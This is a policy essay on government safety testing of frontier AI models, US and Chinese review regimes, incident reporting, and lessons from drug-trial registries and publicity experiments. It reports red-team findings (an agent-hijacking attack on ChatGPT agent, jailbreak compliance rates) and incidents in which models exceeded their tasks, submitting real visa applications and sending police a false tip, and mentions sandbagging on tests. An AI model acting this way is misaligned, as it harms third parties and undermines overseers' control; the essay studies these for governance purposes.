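An executive order signed by President Biden in October 2023 also required American developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which left only the voluntary testing agreements. That June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

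AISI reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models in two years. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Because AISI counted models and CAISI counted evaluations, the totals don't show which institute did more testing.

CAISI has published detailed findings on only a small share of its evaluations, and some of the most detailed concern Chinese models that it tested without the developer's help. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI had no access to lose by criticising DeepSeek, so only a comparable report on an uncooperative American company would show that it would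 be as blunt about a developer it depends on.

### Faults the testers found

The clearest success came in July 2025, when CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The flaws looked useless at first because other protections blocked them, but the testers combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

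AISI spent several months attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI says it gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and variants with some protections removed, and that AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. This access was much better than an ordinary customer's and let AISI test each layer of protection separately.

AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. However, for certain biological requests, this took experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Official testing may have contributed to that improvement, but the companies were also working on their safeguards.

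Most of these accounts come from the companies and the institutes, and both want to show that cooperation works. If testers found a serious flaw and the company released the model anyway, outsiders might never hear about it. The record is therefore good evidence that officials can find serious flaws, but it doesn't show how often companies ignore those flaws.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists government evaluators among the sources from which the public learned of recent cases of AI agents misbehaving. Anthropic's September 2026 review of break-ins by its models left out a separate incident that UK government testers had reported. The testers may have caught something the company had missed, though it is unclear how much Anthropic already knew.

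### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He and his officials had grown worried about hacking after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

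The first was to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and then decides which models reach that level.

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order sets no limit on how long everyone else might wait after this small group gets the model.

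An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. It also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer probably couldn't use the licensing clause alone to challenge a delay.

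The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The order also did not direct officials to check whether a company had followed its own safety framework.

The White House told Axios that it had finished the framework on time, at the start of August, but has not published it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. The White House accepted their request to let developers keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference. The framework also reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap for a policy about hacking, because a developer can't recall an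 open model once people have copied it.

The few companies most affected by the rules thus helped shape them, while their smaller competitors and the public could not read them. Stigler's theory of capture would predict trouble from this, though the one known concession, on A/B tests, seems fairly harmless.

### Whether releases now wait for Washington

Since June, the government has limited who can use the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic, regardless of what the order permits. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that this began when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after announcing them, to comply with a government directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June, officials let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable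 5 was still restricted that day.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to release the model in stages and approved access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It released the model widely in July, after the administration approved the wider release.

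In September, a senior official described American review of models before partners receive them as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Adam Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the full title of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare in October.

That description fits the known cases, but they involve only two companies. Public evidence doesn't show that Google, Meta or xAI has had to wait in the same way, and the exclusion of open models suggests that some developers don't have to. Companies also delay releases for their own reasons. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model by six weeks so that researchers could improve the model's protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay might be longer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model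 to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Nobody knows what would happen if a company refused to take part in the framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by the law firm Skadden, that the order provides no penalty for staying out. But they warn that a company that refuses might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Campus Technology lists export controls and research funding as other ways the government could apply pressure.

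The earlier deterrence example assumed that officials who test models by agreement can rarely impose consequences on developers. The June cases suggest that this underestimated the power of the US government, which got a product withdrawn within days. But it acted over national security, and there is no sign that it has ever delayed a model because a company broke a safety promise.

### The request to keep AISI waiting

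American review has also made British testing harder. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's report of the request, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

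Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute didn't have access.

Giving the Americans priority for a few weeks or months might do little harm if AISI still had enough time to test before the public release. But if AISI has to wait until the Americans finish, a company in a hurry may leave it a few days or none. The two institutes have found different kinds of faults, so a model that only one of them examines is checked less thoroughly. Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but it was still shut out at another government's request.

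### A duty to report incidents

In September 2026, American law still did not broadly require AI developers to disclose dangerous incidents (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). California's SB 53 required disclosure of some, but state officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold, according to GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, though EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

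The White House announced a wider duty on 9 October, after Anthropic reported several incidents of its own. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice visa form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted it instead. It sent 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

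The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They added that the process was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) included the full statement and noted that the leaders didn't make clear how the government would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be.

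A week later the task force held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. The members didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The reporting duty therefore rests mostly on the administration's informal power over companies, much like the review of new models.

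Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the next day. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's definitions. A "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, which SB 53 mostly omits. It asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and look for the root cause before restarting a system.

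"Immediately" can only mean immediately after the company finds out. The model sent its false tip to the police in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. A strict deadline would have shortened the delay by only a week or so, because most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. An inspector who could read the company's logs might have shortened the earlier part.

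Hoefer also warns that a candid incident report could help a prosecutor or a plaintiff, as OpenAI's own reports helped California in its lawsuit.

### The accord of September 2026

AI companies made a new set of promises after the request about AISI and before the reporting duty. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

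The accord has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026): technical controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Axios reporter Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

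The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

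The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications.

The dates make part of the accord easy to check. In January anyone can ask each company whether it has an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But a company only has to hire the auditor by the deadline. The schedule sets no date for finishing the audit or publishing the findings. Each company sets its own internal standards, so an auditor might confirm that a company meets a very low one. The companies promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting.

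A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes. It might still annoy an administration that can hold up its next model, which is probably a stronger threat than any reputational cost in 2023. But the threat depends on whether officials care about audits that month, and a company could reasonably guess that they care more about hacking. (Experiments from other industries, discussed later, test how auditors behave when the companies they audit choose and pay them.)

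### China's compulsory assessment

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass an official security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

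The developer tests its own model first. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, including discrimination, violations of privacy, and content that undermines "core socialist values". The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers these risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Officials then question the model. An employee of one company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons, and that the process took months.

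| | What officials mainly test | Who sees the result | Whether officials can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | The developer; the public if AISI or the developer publishes it | No |
| CAISI agreements | Dangerous abilities and safeguards, with a focus on national security | The developer and US agencies; sometimes the public | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability, against a classified benchmark | US agencies, and developers as officials see fit | Not under the order, but they have done so in practice |
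| China's assessment | Political content, discrimination and other harmful output | Officials and the developer; the public sees which services are registered | Yes |

The Chinese system has power over releases and its pass marks are public, so a developer knows much of what it has to achieve. But the tests measure what a chatbot says, so a model could score perfectly and still be able to help a skilled attacker break into a power company. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover the risk from internal use. SB 53 at least covers that risk by requiring a summary.

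China's experience therefore shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before release without stopping its industry from producing strong models. It is much weaker evidence that these reviews improve safety, and their emphasis on political content is a warning that officials may use the power to refuse a release to control political speech.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

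Some secrecy in government testing is justified. Publishing a set of hacking tests would help attackers measure and improve their tools, and developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on the exact questions. Publishing details of a flaw is dangerous until the company has fixed it. Developers also won't give officials access to an unreleased model if its design might reach a competitor.

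None of this explains why the whole framework has to stay secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups asked the president on 9 September to publish it. They ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree about regulation. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions, but wanted it to disclose the standards, the structure and how the process works. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies capture the regulator and keep out smaller competitors.

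Outsiders can't currently check whether officials treat two similar models alike. The suspicion of political motives is plausible, because O'Brien reports that some of Trump's allies blamed Amodei personally for the need for more scrutiny. Customers who hear that a model passed federal review don't know which tests it took or what counted as a pass. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that even developers may not know in advance whether a model will reach the threshold. Nobody outside the process got the usual chance to comment on the criteria.

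Secrecy also removes a check on the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. The centres' staff already work with classified material and don't depend on money from AI developers. Their review would add time and cost, and centres funded by the Pentagon may hesitate to contradict it. But they could catch technical errors without exposing the tests.

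The ChatGPT agent case suggests that a reasonable rule for findings is to fix the flaw and then publish a description of it. For the framework, the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the procedure, the reasons for any delay and how to appeal, while keeping the test questions classified. The five senators who complained in August about opaque standards asked for something similar, including a public answer with a classified annex if necessary.

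Companies give AISI and CAISI access to their models voluntarily, so a promise of access can fail at the same steps as any other voluntary commitment. AISI did not have access to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Mythos 5.1 before their release, and neither Google nor Anthropic is known to have faced a penalty. The risk of losing access also gives an institute a reason to stay quiet when access is late or limited, and the public cannot easily tell a thorough test from a token one.

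AISI and CAISI could make these failures visible without revealing anything dangerous. For each major release, they could publish whether they had access, for how many days, whether they tested the final version, and whether the developer let them test the model without its safeguards. Even from a one-page notice, readers could learn whether the government tests mentioned in a system card lasted an afternoon or a month. A legislature could go further and make access compulsory, as the SAFE AI Act would.

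## Drug trials, where published results can be compared with the regulator's files

Outsiders can't compare a system card with a complete record of the tests the developer ran, so they don't know how much the card leaves out. In medicine they can make this kind of comparison, because drug companies publish trial results in journals and also have to give the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a drug.

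### Two records of the same trials

A company seeking FDA approval must register every trial it intends to use in its application. Before the trial, it files a protocol that sets out how it will collect and analyse the data and names a primary outcome, the main measure of success. Afterwards, it must report the results using that method and give the raw data to FDA statisticians, who do their own analysis. The company therefore can't drop a disappointing trial from the file, or switch to a more favourable measure once it has seen the results.

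In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files to check what journals had published about 12 antidepressants. For the eight older drugs, they used FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews of the other four were on the agency's website. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial, matching articles to trials by details such as the drug, the doses, the number of patients and the lead investigator. If they found no article, they asked the company about the trial, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

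| FDA's conclusion | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the trial look positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. Of all the trials in the FDA's files, 51% were positive. The 11 misleading articles all reported trials in which the drug had no statistically significant effect on the primary outcome. Nine left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one.

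Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the average difference between drug and placebo divided by how much patients' results vary. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data. The drugs beat placebo, but the journals made them look about a third more effective than they were. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, so a doctor couldn't have corrected for it by discounting every article equally.

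Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The developer, not a journal, decides what goes into a system card, so the developer is responsible for any omissions.

FDA staff weighed the negative trials before approving each drug, but the journals still gave doctors the wrong impression, and Turner's comparison appeared 20 years after the agency approved the first of the 12 drugs. Government review can therefore serve officials' own decisions well without correcting the public record.

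### Two newer drugs in both records

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, made the same comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published results exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

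All eight remaining negative trials involved two drugs. For one, vilazodone, the FDA had seven trials on file, two positive and five negative. The company published the two positive ones, so someone who read only journal articles on individual trials would have seen no negative results. One later review, which cited the FDA's file, called the other five results "astonishingly unfavorable".

Desvenlafaxine is a subtler case. In trials 309 (Europe) and 317 (United States), 110 patients took the drug, about 120 took a placebo, and a third group took an older antidepressant. The FDA judged both trials negative. The journal article combined them and reported a significant benefit.

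When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials' results from the FDA's files, the effect size was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Combining small trials can reveal a real effect that neither could detect alone, but it didn't do so here. The article also changed the method for handling patients who dropped out. The main analysis in the company's plan used each dropout's last recorded score as the final one, while the article used a statistical model of all the patients' scores over time, a method many statisticians prefer. The article did give the separate, non-significant results, starting on the fifth page of its results section, but the abstract didn't mention them.

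Journals are probably more reliable on these drugs than they used to be, but the sample is small. If just one company, vilazodone's maker, had published its five negative trials, the share of negative trials reported accurately would have been 80% instead of 47%. The remaining exaggeration in journals fell to about zero in a stricter analysis limited to doses the FDA had clearly approved. However, the FDA approves doses partly based on how well they did in trials, so this analysis tends to leave out doses that did poorly.

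Advance registration of trials is one likely reason for the improvement. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials that researchers had publicly registered before starting, and the rate of registration rose 73% over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring registration for many trials. Turner and colleagues think such rules played a major role, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway. They would like journals to go further and use Registered Reports, in which editors make a preliminary decision to publish a study before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, though few major medical journals did.

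### A legal deadline without fines

The 2007 law also requires sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to post results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The government took a decade to bring in detailed rules on which trials the requirement covered, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials and for 63.8% in total, which left 1,523 trials with no results.

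Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to comply than those with few. That suggests much of the problem was poor administration, since a large company has at least as much reason to hide results as a small hospital. DeVito and colleagues didn't examine whether the missing results were unfavourable, so their figures show how often sponsors broke the rules but not how much this distorted the evidence.

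The maximum fine was then $12,103 a day, so a sponsor a year late could have owed about $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in total, but they found no record of any fine. In Becker's terms, the chance of punishment was close to zero, despite the large penalty. An FDA official told the researchers that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

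A more recent figure is only slightly better. The FDA (2026) said in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the registry. The 2019 figure was 36.2%, but the two analyses may not have counted the same trials. On 30 March, the agency sent reminders about over 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

If a reminder doesn't work, the FDA can send a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. It can fine a sponsor that still hasn't complied after 30 days. In July 2026 the agency's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed eight notices since April 2021 and no fines. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

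The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines and to publish its pre-notices. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines. The campaigners' own paper, written when the FDA had issued only five formal notices, says those notices were highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. A credible threat therefore seems to work on the sponsor who receives it. But with a handful of notices for thousands of overdue trials, most sponsors could reasonably expect never to get one.

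### What public trackers added

Because the FDA didn't publicly track compliance, Goldacre's group at Oxford built a website that does. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists every overdue trial and its sponsor, and totals the fines the government could have imposed. In *The TrialsTracker*, Powell-Smith and Goldacre (2016) had introduced an earlier version that showed how many results each sponsor was missing.

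The American tracker had no obvious early effect. It went online in 2018, and the share of trials reported on time stopped rising that July. Nobody can check whether compliance would have been worse without it.

Europe did better at getting trial results reported. According to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (2025), campaigners used a similar tracker for EU trials to press policymakers and institutions, and the reporting rate rose from 50% in January 2018 to 84% in September 2023. British politicians added pressure in January 2019, when a House of Commons committee wrote to universities telling them to comply by that summer (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, 2022). A tracker used this way is a good example of what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm. But the tracker, the campaign and the political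 pressure all came within a few years of each other, so their separate effects are unknown.

The report-cards paper also describes smaller interventions. In a randomised experiment in 2014, researchers emailed some investigators to remind them to post results. Six months later, results were available for 24% of their trials, compared with 14% in the group that got no email. Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine set up a compliance programme, and the share of its trials breaking the rules on registration and reporting fell from 44% in 2015 to 2% in 2020, though there was no comparison group. At a Berlin hospital, researchers privately sent investigators a report card on each of their trials. The investigators mostly liked the cards but had changed little a year later, perhaps because some of the trials had ended up to eight years earlier.

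### What AI testing could borrow

AI developers have the same opportunity as drug companies to report results selectively, and a similar motive. They usually want a low score on a safety test, because a low score shows that the model can't do something dangerous. The score depends on choices such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use, so a developer that dislikes a result can often find a reason to run the test differently.

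Suppose a model is above a danger threshold, and each version of a test has a 20% chance of wrongly putting it below. A developer that runs five independent versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one reassuring result (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). If it publishes only that result, the system card may mislead readers without containing a false statement. If the developer had to commit to one version beforehand, the chance of false reassurance would stay at 20%.

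Before running a test, a developer would register the model version, the method, the settings and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. It could give dangerous details to officials and publish only the test's name and purpose. After the release, readers could compare the registered tests with the card and ask about any that were missing, which takes much less expertise than judging a biology evaluation. A developer could still secretly run a trial version of the test first, but it would have to rely on its staff to keep quiet.

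The developer also shouldn't control the only copy. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can see what a sponsor changed and when. AI companies mostly host their own documents, and Zhu found that they sometimes replace a document without changing its version label. An outside archive would be cheap and could start without a new law.

A comparison like Turner's may eventually be possible in the EU, where developers send officials fuller reports than they publish. But developers would also have to register a list of their tests in advance, because otherwise they could leave the same embarrassing test out of both versions.

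### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Drug researchers broadly agree on how to test an antidepressant. They randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo and compare scores on a depression scale after several weeks. AI researchers have no equally settled way to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A test registered in March might be too easy for the model that is ready in June, and the developer would then have a good reason to change it. A registry could allow dated amendments with reasons, but outsiders would often find it hard to tell whether a change improved the test or the stated reason was an excuse.

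Turner's results are also about whether drugs work, whereas AI safety reports are about harm. Turner and colleagues mention their earlier finding that journal reports of serious side effects in the older antidepressant trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information. Side-effect reporting, the closest medical equivalent to an AI safety report, may therefore have problems of its own, and nobody yet knows whether it has improved as much as reporting on whether drugs work.

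The biggest difference between the approval process and the posting law is that a company can't legally sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, so it hands over its negative trials. Under the posting law, the FDA could only impose fines, which it never did, and more than a third of the results due by September 2019 were missing. The two groups of trials differ, and many of the late sponsors were universities with nothing to sell, so enforcement may not explain the whole gap. Compliance with a voluntary registry of AI tests would still probably be closer to compliance with the posting law than with the approval process.

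What happens after approval is less clear. The FDA lets some companies finish studies after a product is on sale, and *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of these studies are late. But *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) reports research finding that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the approved drugs that had them. These findings could both be true if companies usually finish their studies but take too long.

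Licensing is the most direct way to get comparable power over AI developers, but the medical editors got many trials registered without legal authority, because researchers wanted to publish in their journals. A government department or a large bank could similarly refuse to buy access to a model unless the developer had registered its safety tests in advance.

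## Experiments on publicity in other industries

A registry of AI tests would help outsiders notice a missing result, but noticing it achieves little unless the publicity that follows changes what companies do. Researchers have measured the effects of publicity on restaurants, workplaces and factories, and have studied a voluntary programme in the chemical industry that involved very little publicity. One hypothesis to test against these studies is that publicity works when the message is short, names a firm, is based on a finding the firm did not write, and reaches someone who can act on it.

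### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that show a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window. Inspectors had graded restaurants before then, so the main change was in what diners could see. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that restaurants' inspection scores improved, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and about 20% fewer people were hospitalized with foodborne illnesses.

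For the last of these, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere. Their second comparison was with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner kitchens shouldn't affect. In outline, the calculation is:

Effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

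The result became famous, and nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. Fung, Graham and Weil used the Los Angeles scheme as their model of good disclosure.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded that something other than grading caused the fall in illness in Los Angeles. They had designed a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and found that hospital admissions varied too erratically to reveal even a 20% effect. To find out why the effect had seemed so much clearer in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are much more common than admissions.

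The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state in the years just before the grades, and the main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers brought in stricter safety practices, and cases then fell steeply across the region. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades at all:

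| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found about the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles.

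Ho and colleagues also found a problem in the statistical model. It assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend in the comparison area. If food-related admissions fell by 15% both in Los Angeles and elsewhere, and other digestive admissions didn't change in either place, the formula above would give an effect of zero, but the model would estimate that the grades caused the whole 15% fall. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and corrected this problem, the effect disappeared.

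Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it is not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have had effects beyond the county, which is possible for restaurant chains with branches in several counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that a rule about posting grades in one county's restaurant windows could hardly explain nearly identical declines across the region that began years before the rule.

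So nobody knows whether the grades prevented illness. In an earlier version of the reanalysis, Ho and colleagues noted that sounder methods would miss even a substantial effect in hospital records like these.

The reanalysis didn't cover the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, though some of the rise may be due to more generous inspectors. The cards cost little, but the county had to carry out about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to determine the grades.

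A later study in San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure*, gives better evidence that presentation matters. When the review website Yelp began to show the city's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with those for higher-scoring ones. The researchers then helped add a plain warning only for the low-scoring restaurants, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. The scores were already on the site, so the further fall probably came from making low scores harder to miss. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. But purchase intentions are only an indirect measure of purchases, and a still less direct measure of food poisoning.

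### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a small share of the workplaces it regulates. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversee. When an inspection leads to a large penalty, OSHA often sends a press release to local newspapers and the trade press. In April 2009, for example, it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local paper ran the story the same day the press release came out.

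The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, asked whether such a release makes other employers safer. A simple comparison would be misleading, because workplaces that make the news differ from those that don't. But in May 2009 OSHA adopted a common rule that its regional offices were to issue a release when penalties reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA told only its own staff about the threshold, so employers had little chance to aim for a penalty just below it.

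Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry near facilities on each side of the threshold.

An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one release did. In an earlier working paper, Johnson (2017) had put the number at 40 or more and called that conservative. The exact number seems to depend heavily on the method, but even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

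Researchers can see violations only where OSHA inspects, and a press release may affect where that is, as Johnson explains in an online appendix. For example, if workers who read the news started complaining about minor hazards, inspectors might visit more workplaces that were fairly safe, and compliance would seem to improve when it hadn't. Johnson therefore also looked at inspections that follow a death or a very serious injury, which are less prone to this problem, and found that they became rarer too.

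Another objection is that a press release also announces a fine, so nearby employers may have improved because they expected an inspector rather than because they feared bad publicity. Johnson found improvement only in areas where labour unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. Fear of inspectors should have had some effect everywhere, so this pattern supports his explanation that employers worried about how their workers would respond. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers may make such releases less effective.

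AI developers are in some ways a promising target for this kind of publicity. There are so few of them that every company would hear about an official finding against one. Few of their employees belong to unions, but skilled researchers are scarce and can threaten to leave, which may give them leverage similar to a union's.

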